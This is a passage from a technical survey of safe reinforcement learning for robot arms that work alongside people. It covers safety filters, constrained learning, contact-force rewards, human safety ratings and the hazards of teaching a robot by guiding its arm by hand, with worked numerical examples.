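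The program then returns nothing, so the designer has to decide in advance what the arm does. The filters in that work relax the condition and penalise violations, so that the program always returns an action. As a result, a small violation generally remains whenever the condition restricts the robot. The arm could also stop, which would satisfy the separation rule because that rule never requires a retreat. Stopping may also be better in a crowded workshop, where an arm retreating quickly from one person could hit another.

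A barrier filter can also leave the robot stuck. If the worker stands exactly between the arm and the bracket box, the policy may keep commanding the arm straight ahead while the filter cancels the whole motion. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) cites several studies of such unwanted resting points. Getting stuck doesn't hurt anyone directly, but people tend to step in to free a stuck robot, and many of the accidents in the injury records happened while someone was doing this.

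#### Filtering accelerations

Motors produce torque, which changes an arm's acceleration but can't change its speed instantly. A filter that only limits speed may therefore ask for more braking than the motors can deliver. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, deal with this by applying the barrier idea twice. They treat ḣ + αh as a second barrier with its own rate β, which gives

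ḧ + (α + β)ḣ + αβh ≥ 0

If a joint turns towards its end stop at 0.5 radians per second, and α and β are both 5 per second, then at 0.2 radians from the stop it may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 0.1 radians from the stop, it must decelerate at 2.5 radians per second squared or more.

The researchers tested the filter on a seven-jointed Kinova arm and on H1, a humanoid robot. Without the filter, when the arm's policy started from an unfamiliar position, it drove a joint past its limit and the hardware shut down. With the filter on, the joint stayed within its limit. On the real humanoid, the filter reduced violations from 10.04 per second to 0.80, and all the remaining violations were of joint speed limits. In simulation, there were no violations with the filter on.

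The difference between simulation and hardware is consistent with their error analysis. If the real acceleration can differ from the prediction by up to δ, the speed condition only keeps the robot from exceeding its limit by more than about δ/λ, where λ plays the role of α. Their model of the humanoid had initially been off by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of the robot's weight, and was still imperfect after they corrected it.

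These experiments concern a robot's own joints, torques and self-collisions, not its distance from people, and the policies had finished training. The results on uneven ground are still relevant because conflicting limits left the program without a solution in roughly 5% or 11% of simulated trials, depending on how the filter measured its changes to the action. In a test of fast walking on flat ground, the filter eliminated violations, but every run then ended in a fall. Falling may be better for the robot's joints, but it is probably not better for a bystander. A later section discusses robots that cannot safely stop.

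### Giving the learner only safe actions

A method called ATACOM redefines the policy's actions so that every one of them is safe, whereas the filters so far let the policy propose any action and then correct it. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) illustrates the idea with a point that stays on a sphere by always moving tangent to its surface. ATACOM builds a similar surface from the safety limits and has the policy choose only directions along it.

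The method turns a limit into a surface by adding a slack variable μ, which measures how much room is left before the limit. If a quantity k must stay at or below zero, the surface is the set of points where k + μ = 0. Any movement that uses up room must reduce μ by the same amount, and the equations keep μ from reaching zero.

In the simplest case, with one limit and one direction of motion, the share of the policy's command that reaches the robot is

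βμ / √(1 + β²μ²)

where β is a setting. If β is 10 per metre, a command has 95% of its full effect with 30 centimetres to spare, 29% with 3 centimetres, and 3% with 3 millimetres. The policy can choose actions at random, as exploration requires, and the robot still won't cross the limit. A separate term in the controller moves the robot away if a person approaches.

Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, used ATACOM for online learning on a real robot. An arm that had learned air hockey in simulation scored on 87% of its shots there but only 12% on a real table. After 3,000 practice episodes over about 24 hours, its success rate rose to 71%. It played worse after the first 500 episodes than at the start, yet the largest violation of its limits stayed close to zero throughout the evaluations. This is good evidence that a robot's performance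 can get worse during learning without the robot breaking fixed limits. But those limits concerned the table and the arm's joints. A second robot reset the puck, and the experiment didn't involve anyone in the workspace.

People are harder to avoid than tables because they move. In a two-dimensional simulation with ten obstacles circling at the robot's top speed, a hand-written controller using ATACOM reached its goal without a collision in 90% of episodes when it knew the obstacles' exact velocities. This fell to 64% when it had to estimate the velocities from noisy positions, and to 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. Some failures were timeouts, but Liu and colleagues report collisions even with perfect information, because several limits together sometimes left the robot with no safe move. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) had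 already applied ATACOM to a robot sharing space with a person, using a learned model of the human body's shape.

ATACOM plans only one step ahead. As Robohub explains, it can keep prey away from each predator and still let several predators trap the prey together. Two workers approaching from opposite sides could accidentally trap a robot arm in the same way. A reachability filter handles this case better because it lets the arm move only if it can still come to a complete stop.

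### Does filtering harm learning?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter doesn't have to leave the robot with a worse policy. This answers the common objection that filters make the policy worse by stopping the robot from trying things.

Their theorem treats the filter as part of the robot's environment. A perfect filter allows every action that keeps the robot inside the largest region where it can stay safe forever, and replaces every other action with a safe one. It therefore never interferes with the best safe policy. A policy that proposes unsafe actions gains nothing from them, since the robot carries out safe ones instead. The best result possible with the filter is therefore the same as the best result any safe policy can achieve, and a learning algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary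 environment will also find it in the filtered one.

The theorem is useful, but its conditions are hard to meet. The filter has to be perfect, and Oh and colleagues note that exact methods for computing one become impractical above about six dimensions. A seven-jointed arm already has 14, a position and a speed for each joint, and including a person adds more. The environment must also stay the same over time, but workers get used to a robot and start reaching for brackets earlier. The theorem also covers only the end result of learning, not how long it takes.

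Experiments give mixed results on whether filters speed up learning. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two tasks, with five runs for each method. One filter worked much like a reachability filter, simulating each action followed by a stop, and allowed no violations. On a task that rewarded driving fast around a circle inside a wall, the car learned faster and finished with a higher score with this filter than without one, probably because it lost less time to crashes. On a task with a fixed destination, the filter made little difference to the final score. The experiments didn't include people.

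In Thumm and Althoff's experiment with random goals, the arm learned slightly faster without the filter, though both versions ended at a success rate of about 65%. In a second experiment, the simulated person blocked the direct route. The unfiltered arm hit the person in almost every episode during the first half of training and never learned to reach the goal, while the filtered arm learned to go around. Each collision ended the episode, so the unfiltered arm rarely experienced anything beyond the person. A collision would presumably end the attempt on a real robot too.

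The gap between a real filter and a perfect one probably matters more in practice. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) provides eight simulated tasks for learning robots, with recorded human movements and a version of SARA shield inside the training loop. The filter stops the arm before contact in six tasks and slows it to 5 millimetres per second before any contact in the two handover tasks. At that speed, a 4-kilogram arm carries nearly 10,000 times less energy than the limit for blunt contact with a hand, and would take four seconds to cover the last 2 centimetres.

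With a filter like that, the best policy might be for the arm to stop short and wait for the person to reach out, even if people would prefer it to come to them. The theorem doesn't apply, because the filter blocks many safe actions. The benchmark's main findings concern how hard the tasks are, whether imitating an expert helps, and whether the policies overfit, so they don't show how much a cautious filter reduces performance. Training the same handover policy under several energy limits would be a good way to find out.

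### When the learner comes to rely on the filter

A policy that always trains with a filter gets little feedback that would make it safe without one. Suppose it proposes moving towards a worker's hand at 0.9 metres per second, the filter reduces this to 0.6, and the handover succeeds. Liu and colleagues and Oh and colleagues both store the proposed action with the reward in the robot's memory. The learner then raises its value estimate Q for moving at 0.9 metres per second, although the arm has never moved that fast near a hand.

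This does no harm while the filter is running. But if someone switches the filter off, or it fails without stopping the arm, the arm will carry out the actions the policy has been proposing. Oh and colleagues prove their result only for a policy that runs with the same filter it trained with. Their paper also cites earlier reports of the opposite mismatch, in which a policy that didn't take the filter into account kept triggering it, and the robot oscillated between the policy's commands and the filter's.

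Storing the corrected action instead would make the memory accurate, but the learner would then have no data on the actions it keeps proposing and might badly overestimate their value.

Another option is to penalise the policy for needing correction. *HULK* (2026), a method for teaching humanoids to move while exerting large forces, uses a barrier filter during training and subtracts more reward the further the filter has to move the proposed joint positions. A correction of 0.5 radians incurs about 63% of the maximum for this part of the penalty, and one of 0.1 radians about 4%. After training, the robot works without the filter. The penalty should make the policy safer, but *HULK* acknowledges that the unfiltered policy doesn't inherit the mathematical guarantee. Near people, it makes more sense to train with the penalty and keep the filter on afterwards. ContactRL, described in a later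 section, also builds safety into the reward.

If a policy learns to rely on the filter, more unsafe actions also get past it. A policy that acts 10 times a second takes 288,000 actions in an eight-hour shift. If 1% of them are unsafe and the filter misses one unsafe action in 10,000, about one gets through every three or four shifts. If reliance on the filter raises the unsafe share to 20%, nearly six get through every shift.

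Even that calculation may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the misses are random. Suppose a box of brackets hides the worker's hand from the camera, and the filter wrongly treats the space behind the box as empty. The arm can move at full speed there, so handovers behind the box finish sooner and earn more reward. Through trial and error, the arm would gradually learn to work more in the space where the filter can't protect anyone. A filter that treats hidden space as occupied would avoid this, but the arm would stop more often.

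An operator can watch for growing reliance on the filter by logging how often, and by how much, it changes the actions of each version of the policy. If the changes become more frequent while the task success rate holds steady, the robot may look as safe as before even though more of its safety now depends on the cameras.

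## Making the learner itself cautious

A safety filter can block a dangerous action, but the policy may keep proposing it. Cautious learning methods are designed to change what the policy proposes. A designer can subtract reward when the robot causes harm, set a limit on harm, or discourage actions whose results the robot can't predict well.

### A price on pressing too hard

Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained a robot arm to pick small objects such as screws out of a person's open palm. The gripper can hardly avoid touching the hand in this task, so the reward has to distinguish gentle contact from rough contact. It has four parts:

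- **Reach:** 500 points for reaching the object, and until then a small penalty that grows with the distance to the hand.
- **Force:** 2 × (50 − F) points on contact, where F is the force in newtons perpendicular to the palm.
- **Smoothness:** a penalty for abrupt changes from one step to the next.
- **Approach:** a term that favours large steps far from the hand and small ones close to it.

A contact at 10 newtons therefore earns 80 points for gentleness, and one at 100 newtons loses 100. But the hard contact also earns the 500 points for reaching the object, for a net gain of 400. Ignoring the smaller terms, the net gain falls to zero only at 300 newtons. Because the discount factor is 0.99, a gentle contact worth 580 points is no better than an immediate 100-newton one if it takes 37 steps longer. A policy trained with this penalty will still use more force if that gains it enough reward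 elsewhere.

The force penalty still made a large difference in simulation. When the reward included only the reach term, 52% of attempts exceeded 50 newtons. Adding the penalty at half its final weight cut this to 13%, and the full reward cut it to 0.2%, with a success rate of 87.7%.

At 1,000 handovers a day, a violation rate of 0.2% means about two violations a day. The 50-newton threshold is a third of the recommended limit for clamping the back of a hand, so a violation doesn't necessarily mean an injury. The rate is uncertain, because Mulkana and colleagues also report one violation in 1,000 episodes, or 0.1%. Even two violations in 1,000 episodes are compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%.

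A penalty offers no protection early in training, because the learner has to make some hard contacts before it can learn to avoid them. In ContactRL, those contacts were with a simulated hand.

### A budget for expected harm

Choosing the weight of a penalty by hand is awkward, because nobody knows in advance how many violations a given weight will allow. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set the limit directly. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write the problem as

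maximise J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r_t] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, r_t the reward at step t, c_t a cost such as 1 for each contact above the force limit, and d the budget. The usual way to solve it combines the two quantities in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The learner changes the policy to increase L, and after each round it adjusts the multiplier λ:

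λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint.

Suppose the budget allows violations in 0.2% of handovers, η is 100, and there is no discounting. A policy that violates the limit in 2% of handovers raises λ by 1.8 per update. Once violations fall to 0.1%, λ drops by 0.1 per update, and the policy gradually becomes bolder again.

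The penalty weight λ rises only after violations have happened, so people near the robot would be exposed to them before it becomes more cautious. The delay also makes λ overshoot, and training can swing between too little caution and too much. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that these swings cause violations during training. They reduced the swings by making λ respond to the current violation rate and its trend as well as to the accumulated total. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the swings with a more elaborate controller, but tests it only in simulation.

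Mulkana and colleagues compared their hand-tuned reward with two constrained methods. A Lagrangian method matched the hand-tuned reward's 0.2% violation rate but completed only 55.6% of the simulated pickups. Constrained Policy Optimization, which restricts each policy update so that the constraint should stay nearly satisfied, completed 33.3% and violated the force limit in 2.4%. These results suggest that constrained methods don't always beat a well-chosen penalty, though the researchers may have tuned their own method more thoroughly than the others.

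#### Why an average protects a person poorly

A robot can stay within an average budget while repeatedly hurting the same person. Suppose 20 workers each take 50 brackets a day from the robot. Two violations in those 1,000 handovers meet a 0.2% budget, but if both happen to the one worker who reaches with the left hand, that worker's rate is 4%.

Averaging can also hide severe contacts. If the cost is the number of newtons above 50, an average budget of 0.5 newtons per handover permits one 550-newton contact in every 1,000 handovers, provided the other 999 stay below 50. Discounting also understates later harm. With a discount factor γ of 0.98, a blow at step 100 counts for only 13% as much as the same blow at the start.

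Risk-sensitive methods focus on the worst outcomes instead of all of them. In the severity example, the excess force averages 50 newtons across the worst 1% of handovers, a hundred times the overall average. This figure is difficult to estimate because the learner has very few events to base it on.

Another option is to apply the limit separately in each situation, using a network that outputs a different λ for each. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to stabilize this training, which it describes as a previously open challenge. Separate limits would suit a shared workspace much better, because the left-handed worker's situation would have its own limit.

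### Distrusting unfamiliar actions

A learner can also treat its own ignorance as a cost. Wendl and colleagues start with a cautious policy that is safe but performs poorly. A group of neural networks learns to predict what each action leads to, and the disagreement among their predictions, σ, serves as a measure of how unfamiliar the action is. The method then estimates the future cost of taking action a in situation s and following the cautious policy afterwards, with an extra charge for unfamiliarity at every step:

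Q_c(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ(c_t + κσ_t)]

where κ sets the size of the charge. The robot may take the action only if the cost so far in the episode plus this estimate is below the budget d. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

Suppose the robot has a risk budget of 1.0 and has used 0.3. A familiar action with a predicted risk of 0.2 and an unfamiliarity penalty of 0.1 brings the total to 0.6, so the robot may take it. An unfamiliar action with the same predicted risk but a penalty of 0.8 brings the total to 1.3, so the robot falls back on the cautious policy. The learner can still practice risky actions in its own predictive model without hurting anyone.

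Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. They tested the method on a small remote-controlled race car that learned to drive around tyres. Over five training runs, the car roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the budget throughout. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) reach a similar guarantee in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* by requiring the policy to satisfy the limits under every model in a plausible set. They also tested their method on a real robot.

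| Method | While the robot is learning | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | No limit on harm | Usually less harm, but no fixed limit |
| Lagrangian constraint | No reliable limit, because λ reacts late | Average cost near or below the budget, if training has settled |
| Unfamiliarity charge with a cautious fallback | Expected cost within the budget in each episode, with high probability, if the assumptions hold | The same |

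These assumptions are hard to meet around people. The fallback policy must be safe, and the environment must follow fixed rules. The second assumption fails once workers adapt to the arm, as it does for the theorem on perfect filters. The range given by the uncertainty estimates must also contain the true value, but networks trained only on the day shift may make similar predictions about the night shift that are all wrong. The guarantee also applies to an expected cost, so it has the weaknesses of an average. Wendl and colleagues list limits on particular states as future work.

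### ContactRL with real hands

All of ContactRL's learning took place in simulation. For the trials with people, Mulkana and colleagues froze the policy and added an energy filter, a barrier function that slows any command that would give the arm more than 0.30 joules. Twelve healthy participants each held out five objects in two positions, repeating each combination three times, for 360 handovers. The force perpendicular to the palm stayed below 10 newtons throughout, and below 7 newtons in 95% of the trials.

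These contacts are gentle, but probably not because of the energy filter. Mulkana and colleagues assume a moving mass of 0.93 kilograms, which makes the speed limit 0.80 metres per second. They state that the 0.30-joule cap keeps the force below 50 newtons. But by the spring formula used earlier for contact limits, 0.30 joules would produce 212 newtons on a clamped hand and, at that speed, about 133 on a free one. To keep the force on a clamped hand below 50 newtons, the cap would have to be about 0.017 joules. The assumed mass may also be too low. If the effective mass were 3 kilograms, the arm would carry 0.97 joules at the permitted speed, twice the limit for blunt contact with a hand.

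The low forces more likely came from the policy's slow final approach and from the participants, whom the researchers had told to be cautious. In separate tests, only half of the arm's reaches ended within a centimetre of the target, and some participants moved their hands slightly to complete the pickup, which a busy worker might not do. The researchers say these hand movements didn't affect the force measurements.

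#### What zero violations can prove

If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence, roughly 3/n. For 360 trials that is about 0.8%, or eight violations in 1,000 handovers, so there were too few real-world trials to confirm the 0.2% rate from simulation.

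The 360 trials weren't independent either, because each person contributed 30. If violations depend mainly on how a particular person holds out a hand, the sample size is closer to 12. With no violations among 12 people, as many as 22% of people could still experience one in a similar session. Yu (2026), in *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction*, sensibly proposes reporting the number of participants separately from the number of interactions.

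A company would need about 30,000 handovers without a violation to show that violations occur in fewer than one in 10,000. At one handover a minute, that takes more than 60 eight-hour shifts. The policy would have to stay the same throughout, so an arm that keeps learning could never finish the test.

### Practising on simulated people

Training in simulation keeps a robot's worst mistakes away from people. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to lift a simulated person from a bed into a wheelchair. In the harder version of the task, an ordinary learner succeeded in one of five training runs. In the other four, it carried the person upside down by the ankles once, flipped the person through a full circle once, and launched the person into the air twice. This learner earned some reward for bringing its hands close to the person, but its reward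 for transport depended only on how close the person got to the wheelchair.

Miller and colleagues changed the reward so that the robot earned little for moving a person when its arms were more than about 30 centimetres from the person's body. This change and a suggested path made the robot carry the person in much the same way in every run. Training took about an hour, with 2,048 simulated copies running in parallel. A robot trained this way before it starts work should make far fewer gross errors than one that starts untrained.

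A robot trained in simulation can still make errors that the simulation didn't represent. The simulated wheelchair was fixed to the floor, so the simulation didn't show that some forces were large enough to tip a real one over. When the researchers replayed recorded motions on the physical robot with a 15-kilogram mannequin, the same motion sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They regard safety as a fundamental barrier to trials with people, because a typical neural network doesn't guarantee that a small change in the situation won't lead to an unsafe action. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) also warns that a policy transferred from simulation can endanger people nearby.

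Yu calls the human "the least faithfully simulated component". ContactRL's simulated hand was a flat plate weighing half a kilogram, which can't flinch or close its fingers around the gripper. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026), Ban, Nagai and colleagues built a more responsive simulated person from recordings of six people, and varied its strength and body size. It learned to cooperate with a robot helping it to stand, but Ban and colleagues didn't design it to respond realistically to unusual robot behaviour, and they filtered such cases out of the training data. Such a simulated person is therefore least informative after the robot has made a mistake, when a real person might grab the arm or fall.

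Ordinary human movement can also make a robot fail. In *GenH2R* (2024), six people handed objects to a robot trained in simulation. The robot succeeded in 90% of handovers when they moved simply, but in 70% when they moved further and faster. The drop shows how much performance can depend on the way people move, though a failed handover isn't necessarily dangerous. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (2023) looked for such weaknesses by training simulated people to make a robot fail while still moving naturally. Policies trained to be robust did better, but some natural-looking motions still made them fail.

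### Learning a small correction

Residual learning keeps a trusted controller in charge and learns only an adjustment to its output:

a = a_base + Δa

where a_base is the trusted controller's action and Δa the learned correction. *Res-HIL* (2026) traces the approach to work by Johannink and colleagues and by Silver and colleagues, who improved conventional controllers in this way. The robot behaves sensibly from its first attempt, and a designer can limit the size of the correction.

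Suppose the bracket arm's trusted controller never approaches a hand faster than 0.3 metres per second, and the learned correction can add at most 0.05. A 4-kilogram arm then carries at most 0.245 joules of kinetic energy, half the limit for blunt contact with a hand, whatever the policy learns. An engineer can therefore check this worst case once instead of after every update.

*Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025) used such corrections to train a humanoid with five-fingered hands entirely in the real world, and says exploration was safer partly because the size of the corrections could be controlled. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) warns that random exploration can still create hazards and destabilise the base policy. They can both be right, because a correction that moves the robot only slightly in free space can produce a large force in contact. At a stiffness of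 3,000 newtons per metre, moving the target position 2 centimetres further into a person's trapped hand adds 60 newtons of force.

A compliant base controller reduces this problem. In *Residual Compliant Policy*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a correction in simulation on top of a learned policy that also chooses between a stiff and a soft setting. On a real arm that flipped and pushed objects, the combination succeeded in all 40 trials, compared with 35 of 40 for the base policy alone. But they used only two fixed stiffness settings, partly because their tasks didn't involve a human partner, whose compliance changes.

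When a robot works with a person, the base controller itself may be wrong. If it moves the arm to where the worker's palm usually is, but the worker has moved 20 centimetres to the left, a correction limited to 2 centimetres is too small. Raising the limit would help the arm adapt but also weaken the protection. And if both the base controller and the correction come from simulation, the same wrong assumption about people can affect both.

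### Learning from people's safety ratings

Another approach is to ask people whether the robot's behaviour feels safe and use their answers as reward. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, screened 199 records and found 20 studies that examined both how people taught a robot and how the robot affected them. All 20 had real participants, but not all put them near a physical robot. The review cites six that used computer simulations and five that used realistic mock-ups, with two studies in both groups. Researchers often trained the robot in simulation before collecting feedback, which spares participants the earliest mistakes. Only one of the 20 studies measured whether people felt safe.

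In Coroiu and colleagues' own experiment, participants wore virtual-reality headsets and sorted crates while a simulated humanoid delivered more. The humanoid followed a script that stopped it within 1 metre of anyone, and the experiment did not train a policy. Participants gave a thumbs up or down on whether the robot kept enough distance. One group rated it whenever they liked, while the software prompted the other group after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The analysis covered 44 people.

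Prompting produced about nine ratings per person, compared with five when people volunteered them. But 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, and they had almost no relation to how safe people later said they had felt. Volunteered ratings matched those later reports much more closely. The slopes relating ratings to felt safety differed by 1.0 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.13 to 1.9). For a learning robot, a button that the worker can press at any time therefore looks more useful than a regular survey.

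The experiment doesn't establish whether felt safety matched physical safety, because the researchers never compared the two directly. They did compare the ratings with how soon the robot would have hit the person if it had kept its course and speed. Their estimates don't support their conclusion that volunteered ratings are more sensitive to physical danger. Greater danger was associated with slightly fewer approvals among prompted ratings and, if anything, slightly more among volunteered ones. The intervals for the slope of the prompted ratings and for the difference both include zero.

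A worker can feel at ease beside an arm with a sharp corner hidden behind its gripper, so ratings are better suited to teaching a robot how much distance people want than how hard it may press. Yu adds that people and robots adapt to each other, so better ratings don't always mean a better policy. If a worker gets used to an arm passing close by and stops pressing thumbs down, the ratings will improve even though the arm passes as close as before.

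## Teaching a robot by moving its arm by hand

In kinesthetic teaching, a person shows a robot a task by moving its arm through the motions by hand. Because the teacher has to stay close to the robot, safety depends on how the arm responds to a push and what it does when the teacher lets go.

### From a push to a policy

The controller first makes the arm easy to move. The motors support the arm's weight, which is called gravity compensation, and stop pulling the arm towards a target. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025) does this by setting the stiffness and damping of an impedance controller very low. The teacher then has to overcome little more than the arm's inertia and friction.

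As the teacher performs the task, software records the gripper's position many times a second. The recording contains a path but no motor commands, because the motors aren't following any. To recover the commands, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, reset the objects, let the arm replay the recorded path by itself, and stored the difference between each recorded position and the arm's current one as the command. The replay also gave them camera images without the teacher's hand in view. They then trained a neural network to predict the commands from the images and the arm's position.

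The teacher should step back before replay begins, because the arm will be making the motion under its own power for the first time. For *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), Vanc, Behrens and colleagues collected 168 demonstrations by hand guiding and two remote methods. They judged about 4% unsafe to replay repeatedly because the motion could damage the robot or the task board.

Replaying a demonstration reproduces its positions better than its forces. If a teacher presses down on a soap dispenser, the recorded path ends where the gripper stopped, and an arm that aims for that point exerts almost no force. At a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, pressing with 20 newtons requires a target 10 millimetres further down. Li, Cui and Sadigh had no force sensor, so when a replay failed, they added the position errors from that attempt to the commands and tried again. This worked, but the motion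 was jerky, and the resulting policy did worse than policies trained on remote demonstrations.

### How heavy the arm feels

Many systems use admittance control for hand guiding. The controller measures the force on the arm and computes how a simple imaginary object would move under it:

M·a + D·v = F

Here F is the measured force, M a virtual mass, D a virtual damping, a the acceleration and v the speed. The equation has no spring term, so the arm stays where the teacher leaves it. Under a steady push, the acceleration falls to zero and the speed settles at F/D. With D at 20 newton-seconds per metre, a steady push of 10 newtons moves the arm at 0.5 metres per second.

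Lower damping makes the arm feel lighter, but the same push moves it faster. At 0.5 metres per second, an arm with a real effective mass of 4 kilograms slightly exceeds the energy limit for blunt contact with a hand. The arm also coasts a distance of M·v/D after the teacher lets go. The table compares an illustrative light setting with two from recent experiments, one by Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *A Unified Dynamic Force Guidance Framework for Performance-Optimized Kinesthetic Teaching* and one by Johannsmeier and Narang.

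| Setting | M | D | Speed under a 10 N push | Coasting distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative light arm | 4 kg | 20 N·s/m | 0.50 m/s | 10 cm |
| Li, Wu and colleagues | 16 kg | 120 N·s/m | 0.08 m/s | 1.1 cm |
| Johannsmeier and Narang | 1 kg | 100 N·s/m | 0.10 m/s | 0.1 cm |

A robot arm with higher damping can still be easy to guide, though it moves slowly. In a study by Li, Wu and colleagues, ten people guided an arm along a path of about 42 centimetres, and with fixed settings their peak force averaged only 4.8 newtons. At that damping, a push of that strength moves the arm at 4 centimetres per second.

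### What can go wrong while someone holds the arm

An admittance-controlled arm can start to shake when it pushes against something stiff. The robot always responds to a force slightly late. If the teacher's arm acts like a spring of stiffness K and the delay is T seconds, a short delay reduces the effective damping to roughly

D − K·T

Once the remaining damping is negative, each swing is larger than the last. With damping D of 20 and a delay of 10 milliseconds, the arm's stiffness can reach 2,000 newtons per metre before this happens. A relaxed arm of 300 newtons per metre would leave 17 units of damping, but a tensed arm of 2,500 would leave −5. Letting go removes the arm's stiffness, but a startled teacher will probably grip harder, which makes the shaking worse.

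A rigid bench can be far stiffer than any human arm, so contact with it can also cause shaking. To prevent the shaking, Johannsmeier and Narang raised the damping until the interaction was stable, then reused that setting for four assembly tasks. They didn't test how much the result depends on the settings or prove stability.

#### Pinching

Even an arm whose motors only cancel gravity can pinch someone, through the leverage described earlier. If a teacher pushes with 30 newtons on a gripper 60 centimetres from a joint, the links can squeeze a hand caught 5 centimetres from that joint with 360 newtons, more than twice the recommended limit for clamping the back of a hand.

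The position of the force sensor also affects safety. Johannsmeier and Narang's robot estimates force from the torques in its joints and can't distinguish the teacher's push from contact with the surroundings. This is a drawback for teaching, but it can help if the gripper traps the teacher's other hand against the bench. The trapped hand's resistance offsets the push, and the arm stops advancing when the two are equal. A sensor that measured only the force on a handle would not measure that resistance, so the controller would keep driving the arm forward for as long as the teacher pushed.

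#### Sudden joint motion

In some postures, called singularities, the joints have to turn extremely fast to produce even a slow movement of the gripper. A teacher who watches only the gripper may drag the arm into a singularity without expecting the robot's elbow to swing. When Li, Wu and colleagues tested ordinary hand guiding near a singularity, the joint speeds rose sharply and the robot shut itself down.

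Their remedy increases the virtual mass and damping in the direction where the arm moves least easily. Halfway between the warning threshold and the singularity, the resistance is about 26 times higher, so a 10-newton push moves the arm at 3 millimetres per second. They also added a virtual force of up to 15 newtons that steers the arm towards better postures. The average peak effort was 8.8 newtons with the extra resistance alone and fell to 7.0 newtons with the steering force added.

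The virtual force can keep moving the arm after the teacher stops pushing. Li, Wu and colleagues prove that once the arm moves faster than 0.125 metres per second, its virtual energy cannot keep growing beyond what a push of the teacher's strength could supply. But this is a bound on energy in an idealised model, which leaves out the delay that causes shaking. They also count the teacher as supplying energy even when the teacher is pulling against the motion.

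#### A wrong payload setting

Gravity compensation works only if the software is set to the correct mass for whatever the gripper is holding. If it is set for an empty gripper but the arm holds a 1.5-kilogram part, about 15 newtons of weight are left uncompensated. An admittance controller responds as if someone were pushing down, and with the damping D at 20 the arm sinks at 0.74 metres per second. If the software is set for the part and the gripper drops it, the arm rises at the same speed, possibly towards the teacher's face.

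An arm that is learning to handle objects repeatedly picks them up and drops them, often by mistake, so a fixed payload setting will often be wrong. A simple precaution is to measure the force briefly before hand guiding begins, while nobody is touching the arm. A reading well above zero suggests a wrong payload setting or a faulty sensor.

### Switches and speed limits

OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* describes hand guiding in which the robot moves only while the worker directs it and presses a hold-to-run control. For teaching inside a robot's workspace, it describes a three-position enabling switch, which lets the robot move only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position. The robot stops if the worker lets go or clenches the hand in alarm. Holding a switch also keeps one hand away from the gaps between the arm's links.

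OSHA limits speed during manual teaching to 250 millimetres per second for any part of the machine, so monitoring only the gripper isn't enough. With D at 20, a steady push of 5 newtons reaches that limit. A separate safety function should monitor the speed instead of relying on the teacher to push gently. Li, Wu and colleagues' virtual force would also need to switch off when the teacher stops pushing, to meet the rule that the robot moves only under the worker's direction.

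The teacher should be able to reach an emergency stop without letting go of the enabling switch. The teacher also needs a way to free a trapped hand after a stop by releasing the joints and pushing the links apart. OSHA's guidance draws on American standards and technical reports from 2012 and 2016, which assume conventional programming. In online learning, by contrast, teaching and autonomous motion can alternate every few seconds.

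### Handing control between the person and the policy

When a teacher takes hold of a moving arm, the controller may still have a target from the policy. If that target is 5 centimetres away and the stiffness is 3,000 newtons per metre, as in Johannsmeier and Narang's system, the arm pulls towards it with 150 newtons. To avoid this, they move the target to the arm's measured position and set its speed and acceleration to zero when guiding begins. They note that this reduces the jump in force but doesn't guarantee a maximum force.

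Handing control back to the policy is riskier. In the system, the operator holds a button to pause the policy and guide the arm, and the policy drives the arm again once guiding mode ends. An operator who lets go of the button in alarm could restart autonomous motion with a hand still on the arm. An enabling switch, by contrast, stops the robot when released. A speed limit of at most 0.10 metres per second along each axis makes the restart less dangerous, but the button shouldn't count as a safety device.

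Other systems make the handover of control even less explicit. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²*, the teacher nudges the arm back to a part of the task that the policy knows, and the robot then resumes automatically. In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025), the person pushes gently on the arm while the policy keeps running. This avoids an abrupt handover, but the person is holding an arm that may push in another direction at any moment.

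The arm would be safer if it held still when the teacher released it and resumed only after a separate button press with both hands clear. This might add a second or two to each correction, but it would prevent the kind of unrequested restart that contributed to the forklift death in the injury records.

### Learning from a push

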